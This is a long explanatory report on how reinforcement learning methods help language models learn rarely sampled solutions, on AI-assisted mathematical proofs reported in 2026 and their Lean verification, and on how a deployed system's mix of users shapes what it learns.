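Even when these conditions hold, a model may not find a method fundamentally different from those it can already use. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only model could do all the arithmetic needed to work backwards, but it never learned to work that way. The HAS puzzles come closest to a counterexample, since the model started with no successes and learned to write working programs in a language that the researchers had just invented. However, its training still depended on tests that gave credit for partly correct programs. Writing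 such tests requires knowing what a correct program should do, but not how to write one.

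## How can training reach solutions a model almost never samples?

Trainers can make a rare solution easier to learn by changing the problems, helping the model with its responses, or giving more weight to the few successes it has. Extra weight does nothing until the model has succeeded at least once. The other two approaches can produce a first success, but they usually need something from outside the model, such as a human-written solution.

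### Practising at the edge of what the model can solve

The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* starts by measuring how many tries a model needs to solve each training problem. One round goes like this:

1. Sample 256 responses to every problem and note which try succeeds first.
2. Pick ten problems that take slightly more than 32 tries and ten that are just out of reach at 256.
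3. Have a teacher model write solutions to these 20 problems, and fine-tune the model on them.
4. Train with GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hard ones but also enough that the model sometimes solves.

After three rounds, the share of maths problems that five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could solve within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary RLVR lowered that share by an average of 0.5 points. The total number of unsolved test problems across the five models fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, so they must have stopped solving 38 that they could solve before. In Wu and colleagues' comparisons, by contrast, every trained model lost more problems than it gained.

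The teacher's solutions may account for much of this. Imitating a teacher can widen the range of problems a student solves, and the ordinary RLVR runs had no teacher. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first try and 78% within 256 tries. Many of its responses probably hit the token limit or gave the answer in the wrong format, so the model may have solved some of the new problems without getting better at mathematics.

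Adding easier problems to training doesn't necessarily help a model with hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already tuned to follow instructions, failed on each of 128 tries. They trained the model on 256 of these together with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. Its score on the hard problems rose faster at first than when it trained on hard problems alone, but levelled off lower.

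Every update changes the same network, and the problems that already earn rewards dominate the updates. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem made the hard one much slower to learn. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that training on shorter arithmetic problems helped with longer ones, but all their problems needed the same kind of reasoning.

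### Chaining solved problems together

Training can also run short of problems that are hard enough. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 12,000 maths problems, sampling eight responses to each. A problem provides no training signal when all eight responses are correct. Within 50 steps, this was the case for over half the problems, and the share later settled at around 75%.

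Xu and colleagues make solved problems useful again by linking them. In one example, the first problem is to sum the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, and its answer is 7. The second is to simplify an expression containing the number 1. In the combined problem, X is the first answer, and Y, defined as 6 less than X, replaces the 1. The solver must find X to find Y, but the final answer is the same as the second problem's, so the verifier needs no new answer key.

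If a model solves each of two problems 90% of the time, all eight responses to either problem will be correct 43% of the time. Assuming independent errors, the model solves the linked pair 81% of the time, so all eight responses to the pair will be correct 19% of the time. More groups of responses therefore contain a failure to learn from.

After training on pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. Its average over six ordinary benchmarks also rose, from 28.1% to 30.3%. When Xu and colleagues put two problems in one prompt without linking them, the average fell to 24.8%. When they linked the problems but supplied the value of X, it was 28.0%. So the gain seems to depend on the model having to find the first answer and use it.

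The only outside help is a language model that writes and checks the combined problems. These scores are averages for a single try, so they don't show whether the model can solve anything new. A model that already solves 40% of longer chains mainly needs to become more reliable rather than discover new solutions. Chaining problems that it never solves would only make them harder.

### Starting partway through a solution

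Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the trainer puts the first five steps in the prompt, the model only has to get the last five right, which happens with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance that a group of 16 responses includes at least one correct solution rises from 1.6% to 40%.

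Practice from the halfway point can then help with the full problem. If it raises the success rate on each of the last five steps to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 1.8% of the time (0.5⁵ × 0.9⁵), even though it has never earned a reward for a full solution.

Qu and colleagues applied this idea to their hard problems. For each one, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model could succeed at least once. They then trained the model on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings. The updates used only the text the model had written, so it didn't learn to imitate the openings.

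With 16 tries per problem, the resulting model solved 10% more of the hard training problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition benchmarks, with no openings supplied, it solved up to 58% of problems on one try and 83% within 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model. Sixteen tries is too few to rule out sharpening on the benchmarks. The gain on the training problems is better evidence of expansion, because the base model had failed each one 128 times.

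The model improves on problems without an opening, even though it still has to find the first steps by itself. Qu and colleagues think this is because it often restates or rechecks the opening as it works, and so practises reasoning that it could also reach from the bare problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. It then did better on problems with openings and worse on those without.

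(Yang's small test of hints, by contrast, found almost no benefit on other problems, though its training runs were short.)

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the length of the opening during training. It cuts a reference solution into segments, shows one more segment if every response to a problem fails, and removes one if any response succeeds. In the ten-step example with groups of 16, a group would contain a success 40% of the time with five steps revealed and 64% of the time with six. The opening would therefore stay at around five or six steps at first, then shrink as the model improved. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) also adjusts how much of the solution to show, and reports that its models learned to solve problems that neither supervised fine-tuning nor ordinary reinforcement learning could.

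### Reusing earlier successes

These methods need someone to have solved the problem already. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from correct responses that the base model produced in earlier sampling, so the only outside help is computation. Finding a rare correct response takes a lot of computation, but the trainer can then reuse parts of it as openings many times. Even when the model trained only on problems with openings, its test scores on the original problems rose substantially. However, the method has no openings for problems that the base model never solves.

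Saved responses also become a poor match for the model as it changes, according to *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026). It saves a trained model instead of responses. The trainer runs reinforcement learning once, then starts again from the base model with the earlier trained model as a helper. In one of every 16 responses, the helper replaces a token y whenever

log π_current(y) − log π_helper(y)

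is above a set threshold, meaning that the current model was much more confident in that token than the helper. This resembles the hybrid in which Zhang, Lu and colleagues borrowed about one token in 25 from a trained model, except that here the current model also learns from the result if the answer is correct.

The help stops after 60 steps. The second run learns faster than an ordinary run and reaches higher accuracy on AIME 2024, but a fair comparison of compute must also include the first run. The helper was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it may never have learned to solve the hardest problems either.

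### Withdrawing worked examples

The help in a prompt doesn't have to be part of the solution to the current problem. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, sometimes put two solved examples of other problems before the one the model had to solve. In a run of T steps, the probability of adding them at step t was

0.5 × (T − t) / (T − 1),

so about half the prompts included examples at the start and none did at the end.

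The biggest relative gain was in Q, a programming language for financial databases that works very differently from common languages. A 7-billion-parameter model that saw examples during training solved 26.3% of problems on the first try when tested without them, compared with 5.0% after ordinary GRPO. The GRPO model wrote valid code more often (89% against 81%), but its programs passed fewer tests. It had mostly learned the syntax, while the model trained with examples had learned more about using the language to solve problems.

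Examples raised the untrained model's score in Q from 0% to only 0.4%. Even a small increase can matter when successes are that rare, but the reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for passing some of the tests.

On a word-sorting task, withdrawing examples during training raised the final score from 53.3% to 75.7%. The approach was less reliable with another reinforcement learning algorithm, where it raised scores on three of five puzzle tasks but lowered them on the other two, including a drop from 8.7% to 1.7% on one that involves rotating and slicing grids of numbers. All these scores are for one try without examples, so they show that the gains last after the examples are removed, but not whether they would remain if the model had many tries (large k).

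The reasoning in the puzzle examples came from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train a model without such a teacher. One copy of the model learns to break problems into sub-questions, and is rewarded if a solver that sees them gets the right answer at least once in several tries. Another copy then practises on the problems with the sub-questions in its prompt. When its average reward on a problem is low, it also learns to write the solutions it found this way from a prompt that leaves the sub-questions out.

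This still requires the correct answers to the training problems, but not worked solutions. The sub-questions mainly add computation, because they come from a copy of the same model. Chen and colleagues found that specific sub-questions helped more when the model had one try at a problem, while broader ones helped more when it had many, presumably because a broad hint leaves more ways to solve the problem.

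### Giving rare successes more weight

Even when a model finds an unusual solution, ordinary training may do little to make it more common. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct responses before and after GRPO on 800 training problems. GRPO usually raised the probability of responses that were already likely, but rarely did so for the least likely ones.

When a model solves a problem in several ways, GRPO gives more total credit to the common strategies than to the rare ones. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, 7 using algebra and 1 using geometry. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1, so algebra gets seven times as much total credit as geometry. The method in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) groups correct responses by strategy and shifts credit towards the rare strategies. If the credit were split equally between the two strategies, the geometry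 response would have an advantage of 4 and each algebra response about 0.57.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues instead give a bonus for variety among correct responses, measuring how unusual each one is by its perplexity under the reference model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on olympiad maths. The bonus raised the share of hard problems solved within 32 tries by 7 percentage points over the same training without it. It also restored behaviours that ordinary reinforcement learning had suppressed, such as proposing a hypothesis and backtracking.

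Another option is to reward a group for its best response, which means maximising pass@k instead of pass@1. The gradient of pass@k is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

At k = 8, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 7.5, while one that it solves half the time gets only 0.06. Training therefore puts less emphasis on perfecting solutions that are already common. But Qu and colleagues found that this weighting didn't make their hard problems solvable, and larger values of k gave worse results. There is nothing to weight if the model never succeeds, and when it does succeed, incorrect responses in the same group share the reward, which makes the success stand out less.

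*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* combines the objectives for different values of k in a method called MaxRL. Pretraining maximises the log-probability of text, and the equivalent here would be to maximise log p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. As *RL2ML* (2026) sets out compactly, the gradient of log p is

∇log p = (1/p) ∇p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, and MaxRL with N samples uses the first N. This takes only a small change to the algorithm. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct responses and divides by the number of samples, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct responses. With 16 samples, this makes the update 16 times as large if one response is correct, but only twice as large if eight are.

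The average effect is to multiply ∇p by (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. The table compares this weight with those of other objectives.

| Success rate p | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, N = 16 | MaxRL, N = 128 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 32 | 16 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 72 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The GRPO column assumes unlimited samples. With only 16 samples, GRPO's weight on a very hard problem is about 4, because a single success gives a poor estimate of the true standard deviation. GRPO also gives extra weight to problems the model has almost mastered. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests this may contribute to sharpening.

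The main test used purely pretrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, 16 samples per training problem and four maths benchmarks. At large k, MaxRL beat both the base model and GRPO in 7 of 8 comparisons, while GRPO showed the usual decline. MaxRL used no hints or teacher solutions, so this is good evidence that some of the decline comes from the objective and not from reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues had tried six other algorithms, and none avoided the decline. MaxRL doesn't always learn faster, though. When a smaller model was trained on GSM8K, MaxRL improved it more slowly than the other methods did at first, and overtook them only after about 30 passes through the data.

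Drawing more samples per group makes a success more likely and raises the maximum weight MaxRL can give it. With 16 samples, that weight is at most 16. The weighting doesn't shorten the wait for a first success, which is still about 62,500 groups at a success rate of one in a million. If every step of the solution is equally hard, revealing half of the steps would cut the wait to about 63 groups.

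## Do recent mathematical and scientific results go beyond what humans knew?

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades, and proof-checking programs have confirmed several of them. These proofs exceed human knowledge in the strictest sense, because no human had found them. It is harder to establish how much each proof owes to earlier human work, or whether reinforcement learning contributed much to it.

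### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. A model can't pass Lean's check by guessing a final answer, as it sometimes can in a maths contest.

However, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as typed, so people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Suppose a person wants to prove something about every even number above 2, but accidentally types "above 2 and below 2". No number meets both conditions, so the typed statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even if the intended statement is false.

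The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

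Nobody has read the whole argument. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Alpöge's work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he hasn't released. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Claude then supplied key steps, and that Alpöge concedes he isn't yet an expert in those parts. So mathematicians now have very good reason to believe the hypothesis, but can't yet explain why it is true.

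### Which results have people confirmed?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it need not, because a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents (copies of an unreleased model that ran code and sent each other messages) found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

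A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably correct, but the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof that mathematicians are trying to learn from.

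OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October as *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Later that month it claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about rotating a needle in as little space as possible. OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem. It released the model's output for both so that experts could begin working out what the results mean.

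A third claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof that the theory is mathematically sound. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they did not fully understand the written proof. The theory's other open question, the mass gap, remains unsolved.

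| Result | Machine check | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Complete Lean proof | Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof that differs from the paper | Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled", but is still reviewing it |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete, because a file of numerical data is missing | None yet |
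| Yang–Mills theory is sound | Lean proof of about a million lines | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted it |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for many | Varies by result |

(The claim without an outside force comes from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who posted it on the same day as the Riemann proof.)

### How often do models solve open problems?

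Announcements like these don't show how often the systems fail. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions by an early version of Astra. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, pointed out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but didn't say how many other problems it had tried at that price without success.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used a list of problems fixed in advance. Thomas Bloom maintains a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 open in August 2026, he selected 68 he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

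*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, it solved 5 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

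Astra solved the two original problems in six attempts out of six and four out of four. It solved another in two attempts out of four, and each of the last two in one out of three. So some of these proofs weren't rare if we count each whole run as one sample. But a run lasts for hours, and the model can test and discard many ideas in Lean along the way, so even a 100% success rate per run doesn't mean that a single response would often contain the proof.

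The failures are also weak evidence that the other problems are out of reach. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each run, it would still fail three runs in a row about 30% of the time. Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder as well. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

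According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Those solutions came from outside the benchmark, so they don't change Astra's score, but they show how quickly a list of open problems can go out of date.

### Building on rare successes

A system can reach a result that its model would almost never write in one go if a program checks each small improvement and saves it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does this with computer programs:

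1. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it.
2. The system puts one or more of the best programs so far into a language model's prompt.
3. The language model proposes a change.
4. The scoring program runs the new version.
5. The system saves versions that score well and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and applying a shortcut from 1969 twice takes 49. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying out its formulas and comparing the result with the school method.

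Suppose reaching a new algorithm takes ten improvements, and the model finds each one in 1 of 1,000 proposals. Its chance of making all ten in a single attempt is 1 in 10³⁰. If the system saves each improvement and continues from there, it needs about 10,000 proposals on average. The model's internal numbers never change. What changes is the prompt, which comes to contain a program that the model would practically never have written from scratch. (AlphaZero also learned from its own search, but it trained its network on the results.)

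This works only if the intermediate versions score better than the starting point. A half-finished proof may earn no reward, but a system can break the proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, and have Lean check each one. It still has to choose lemmas that help complete the proof. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues also use Lean to deal with language models' unreliability, and they test the approach on open problems at scale.

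OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort similarly built on earlier successes. Its agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, and OpenAI added that solution to their prompts. Later, OpenAI collected useful ideas from different groups of agents and passed them on. The work used about 130 billion output tokens, enough for about 8 million responses of 16,000 tokens each. For comparison, Wu and colleagues allowed base models at most 8,192 responses per maths problem.

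### Could the answer already have been there?

A correct proof isn't necessarily new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers, according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. A problem can stay listed as open because the person who keeps the list hasn't seen the solution.

A model is less likely to have copied its answer if the problem is unpublished. In *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, Harvey (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 test of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. The mathematicians already knew the answers, so a model that solved one found something that was missing from the public record but not new to humans.

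FrontierMath Erdős comes closer to testing both. Bloom knew of no solution to any of the problems in August 2026, and every model Epoch had tested by late October had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier. The models had no internet access during the test, only software tools and an offline collection of papers dated up to 2022. A model that produces a proof under these conditions almost certainly didn't copy it, unless someone had solved the problem without Bloom noticing.

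OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked under looser conditions. They could read a saved copy of the internet, and OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which helped by suggesting that such problems were within reach. However, OpenAI at first asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, so the initial prompts didn't reveal the answer.

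The rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on related equations and keeping their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data. OpenAI's result on frictionless fluids used no outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge's did, and this difference counts against simple copying.

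In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. An experiment can show that an enzyme works, but not whether the idea came from the model or from the person typing the prompt. Answering that question would require the full conversations and the group's dated laboratory records.

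Even with complete records, it is easier to show that a finished answer was missing than to show that its main ideas were missing. The fluid and Yang–Mills proofs were both new, but people had already worked out much of the approach to each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved fluid flows into one whose speed becomes infinite, but the outside force this required wasn't smooth enough for the prize. The AI systems appear to have overcome that obstacle. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s, but that he knows of no comparable starting point for the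 mass gap.

### Which part of the system made the difference?

These theorems show that a model trained on human text can produce results that humans didn't already have. The narrower claim that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can do could still be true, because a base model might be able to write every step of a new proof while search and Lean find and assemble the steps. Pretraining on more mathematics could also explain an improvement from one model to the next. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Erdős problems, but comparing the two finished products can't show which change in training was responsible.

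A better test would run a base model and its trained version in the same agent system, with the same tools, papers and number of tokens, and count the open problems each solves. Also running both without the search system would show how much search contributes. This would be expensive for a result like Navier–Stokes, since Quanta Magazine reports an estimated computing cost of several million dollars for the original effort. The original effort can't serve as one side of the comparison because OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through.

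## How does the mix of users decide what a deployed system can learn?

A deployed system that learns from use practises the tasks its users bring, in roughly the same proportions. Users often supply the rewards too, by clicking a thumbs-up button, accepting suggested code or complaining about an answer.

### How much a request can teach

Suppose users fall into groups, and group g sends a share w_g of all requests, drawn from its own distribution of prompts D_g. The training objective becomes

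The mix of users sets how much each group counts in the training objective, J(θ) = Σ_g w_g × E_{x ~ D_g} [ E_{y ~ π_θ(· | x)} V(x, y) ]. Here x is a prompt drawn from group g's distribution D_g, y is a response sampled from the system's policy π_θ, and V(x, y) is the value of that response. The objective averages this value within each group, multiplies the average by the group's weight w_g, and sums the results. Improving the responses to one group therefore raises the objective in proportion to that group's weight, if the responses to other groups stay the same.

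A group that sends 1% of the requests gets 1% of the weight in training, and people who never use the system get none. They may still benefit from the system's practice on other groups' tasks.

A request's contribution also depends on the model's success rate p. If the trainer subtracts the average reward from each reward, a correct response gets an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one gets −p. The average squared advantage is then

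p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is also the variance of the reward. It peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and falls to zero at both ends. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives an upper bound on the improvement from one small update that is proportional to this quantity, and *Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses it as a cheap estimate of how much a prompt can teach.

Suppose a system receives three kinds of task, and its mix of users changes.

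| Kind of task | Success rate | p(1 − p) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 0.0475 | 90% | 50% |
| Demanding | 30% | 0.21 | 10% | 40% |
| Out of reach | 0% | 0 | 0% | 10% |

The average signal rises 69%, from about 0.064 to 0.108. All of the increase comes from the demanding tasks, and tasks with a 0% success rate still provide no signal. If those requests had been demanding ones instead, the average would have reached 0.129. The system's overall success rate falls from 88.5% to 59.5%, so it would look worse to its owners even though it has more to learn from.

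The size of the increase depends on the algorithm. With GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that every group with at least one success and one failure has the same total squared advantage. Difficulty affects how often such groups occur: with eight responses, they occur 99% of the time at a success rate of 50%, and 34% of the time at 5% or 95%. Measured by squared advantage, the new mix raises the average signal by only 37%. The average signal more than doubles in Rad and colleagues' idealised GRPO, where the step size is proportional to [p(1 − p)] to the power 3/2.

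The formula also describes only the next update, not the eventual benefit. It gives the same value for a task with a 5% success rate as for one with a 95% success rate, although the first has far more room to improve. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) considers the whole distance from the starting policy to the best one under a KL penalty of weight β. The paper presents p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on this distance, but it is an approximation that works when β is large. At β = 0.1, it gives 2.4 for both tasks, while the paper's exact formula gives 6.5 at 5% and 0.45 at 95%, so the bound fails for the second task.

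Even so, choosing prompts of medium difficulty seems to help in practice. Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on only the maths problems it solved between 30% and 70% of the time. It averaged 30.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 26.3% without the filter. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.8% with the filter and 39.6% without it. Removing only the easy prompts or only the hard ones did worse than no filter. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found that aiming for a 50% success rate on Countdown beat aiming for 30% or 70%. The 30% target brought in too many puzzles that the model never solved.

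A company could use such a filter to correct a lopsided mix of requests, but the filter could select only from requests that users had sent. The company would also need several responses to each request and a way to score them all. A user normally sees and reacts to only one response, so the other scores would have to come from a verifier or another model.

### When a model changes its own training data

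Users also respond to the model. If a coding assistant gets better at debugging, people may use it for debugging more often, and the next version will train on a different mix of tasks. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of feedback for models that make predictions. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.

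A model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on that data gives back the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model's deployment would produce. In symbols, the stable θ_S and the optimal θ_O satisfy

θ_S = the θ that minimises E over z ~ D(θ_S) of loss(z, θ)

θ_O = the θ that minimises E over z ~ D(θ) of loss(z, θ).

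An example adapted from their biased coin shows the difference. Suppose a video service forecasts how likely a viewer is to watch a football match, and promotes the match more when the forecast is higher. When the forecast is 50%, 70% of viewers watch, and each extra point on the forecast adds 0.2 points to that figure. If the service forecasts 70%, it observes 74%. It retrains, forecasts 74% and observes 74.8%. The forecasts settle at 75%, where 75% of viewers do watch, so this model is stable.

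The optimal forecast is 83%, even though only 77% of viewers then watch. The extra promotion makes viewers more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A model that minimizes this error isn't necessarily better for the viewers.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

κ < m/L.

Here κ is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. L limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change (smoothness), and m is the minimum curvature of the loss (strong convexity). Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most κL/m. In the football example, κ is 0.2 and L equals m, so the forecast error shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies close to every optimal one when κ is small compared with m.

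If any of the conditions fails, retraining can go on forever without settling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest. An app that retrained after every jam could switch between two roads indefinitely. The paper also explains that optimal models are harder to identify than stable ones, because checking for stability takes one round of retraining, while checking for optimality means comparing the model with every alternative and the data each would produce.

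People's habits make convergence harder still. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let the population's response depend on its previous state as well as on the current model. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.6, the gap between successive models grows by 20% each round. If people responded only to the current model, the same sensitivity would shrink the gap by 40% each round. They also consider groups that react at different speeds, so some people are still responding to a model that the company has already replaced.

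These theorems concern classifiers and other predictors that learn by minimising a loss. They don't guarantee anything about a language model, whose loss is not strongly convex in its weights. We can plausibly infer from the framework that chatbots shape the requests they later receive, but we can't use the theorems to estimate how strong the effect is.

### Changes that would have come anyway

A shift in requests after an update isn't necessarily a response to the update. Students send more homework questions in term time whichever model is running. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate the two causes by writing the data at time t as a mixture:

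D_t(θ) = (1 − a_t) D(θ) + a_t P_t,

where P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons and a_t is its share.

Outside data makes the feedback easier to control. The convergence condition becomes κ < m/((1 − a)L), where a is the smallest share that outside data ever has. If at least half the data is always independent of the model, users can respond twice as strongly as they could without outside data before convergence is no longer guaranteed. However, the stable point now moves whenever P_t does. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from tracking it is at most proportional to a constant plus the total distance it moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but can work badly when they change fast.

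The formula requires both parts as inputs but doesn't provide a way to tell them apart in a company's records. One way would be to keep a randomly chosen set of users on the old model and compare their requests with everyone else's.

### Users who leave

People who get poor service may stop using a system, and then it no longer receives their data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with a simple rule:

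users next round = users now × share who stay + new users,

where the share who stay falls as the group's error rises.

In one version, a group's error rate is the share of its users who leave each round. With a constant error rate R and b new users per round, the group settles at b/R users. If each of the three kinds of task above brings in 1,000 new users per round, the system ends up with 20,000 users with routine tasks, about 1,430 with demanding tasks and 1,000 whose tasks are out of reach. Users with routine tasks then make up 89% of all users, although they are only a third of new users. The average signal is 0.056, compared with 0.086 if the three groups were equal in size. Real users don't all leave after one failure, but any rule under which failures drive users away tends to remove the people with demanding tasks, whose requests provide the most signal.

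Hashimoto and colleagues show that a fair start doesn't prevent the problem. In a simulation, two groups of equal size began with similar, high accuracy from a shared classifier. One group became slightly smaller by chance, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the smaller one. They prove that an even split is unstable if improving the service for one group harms the other enough and people are quick enough to leave.

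Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a test with people, using autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English in various proportions. The systems were bigram models, which predict each word from the one before. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used the systems to copy out tweets, then said whether they would keep using them. The researchers used 1,000 of these responses to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. Nobody left a real service, and the workers were assigned a dialect for the task regardless of which one they spoke.

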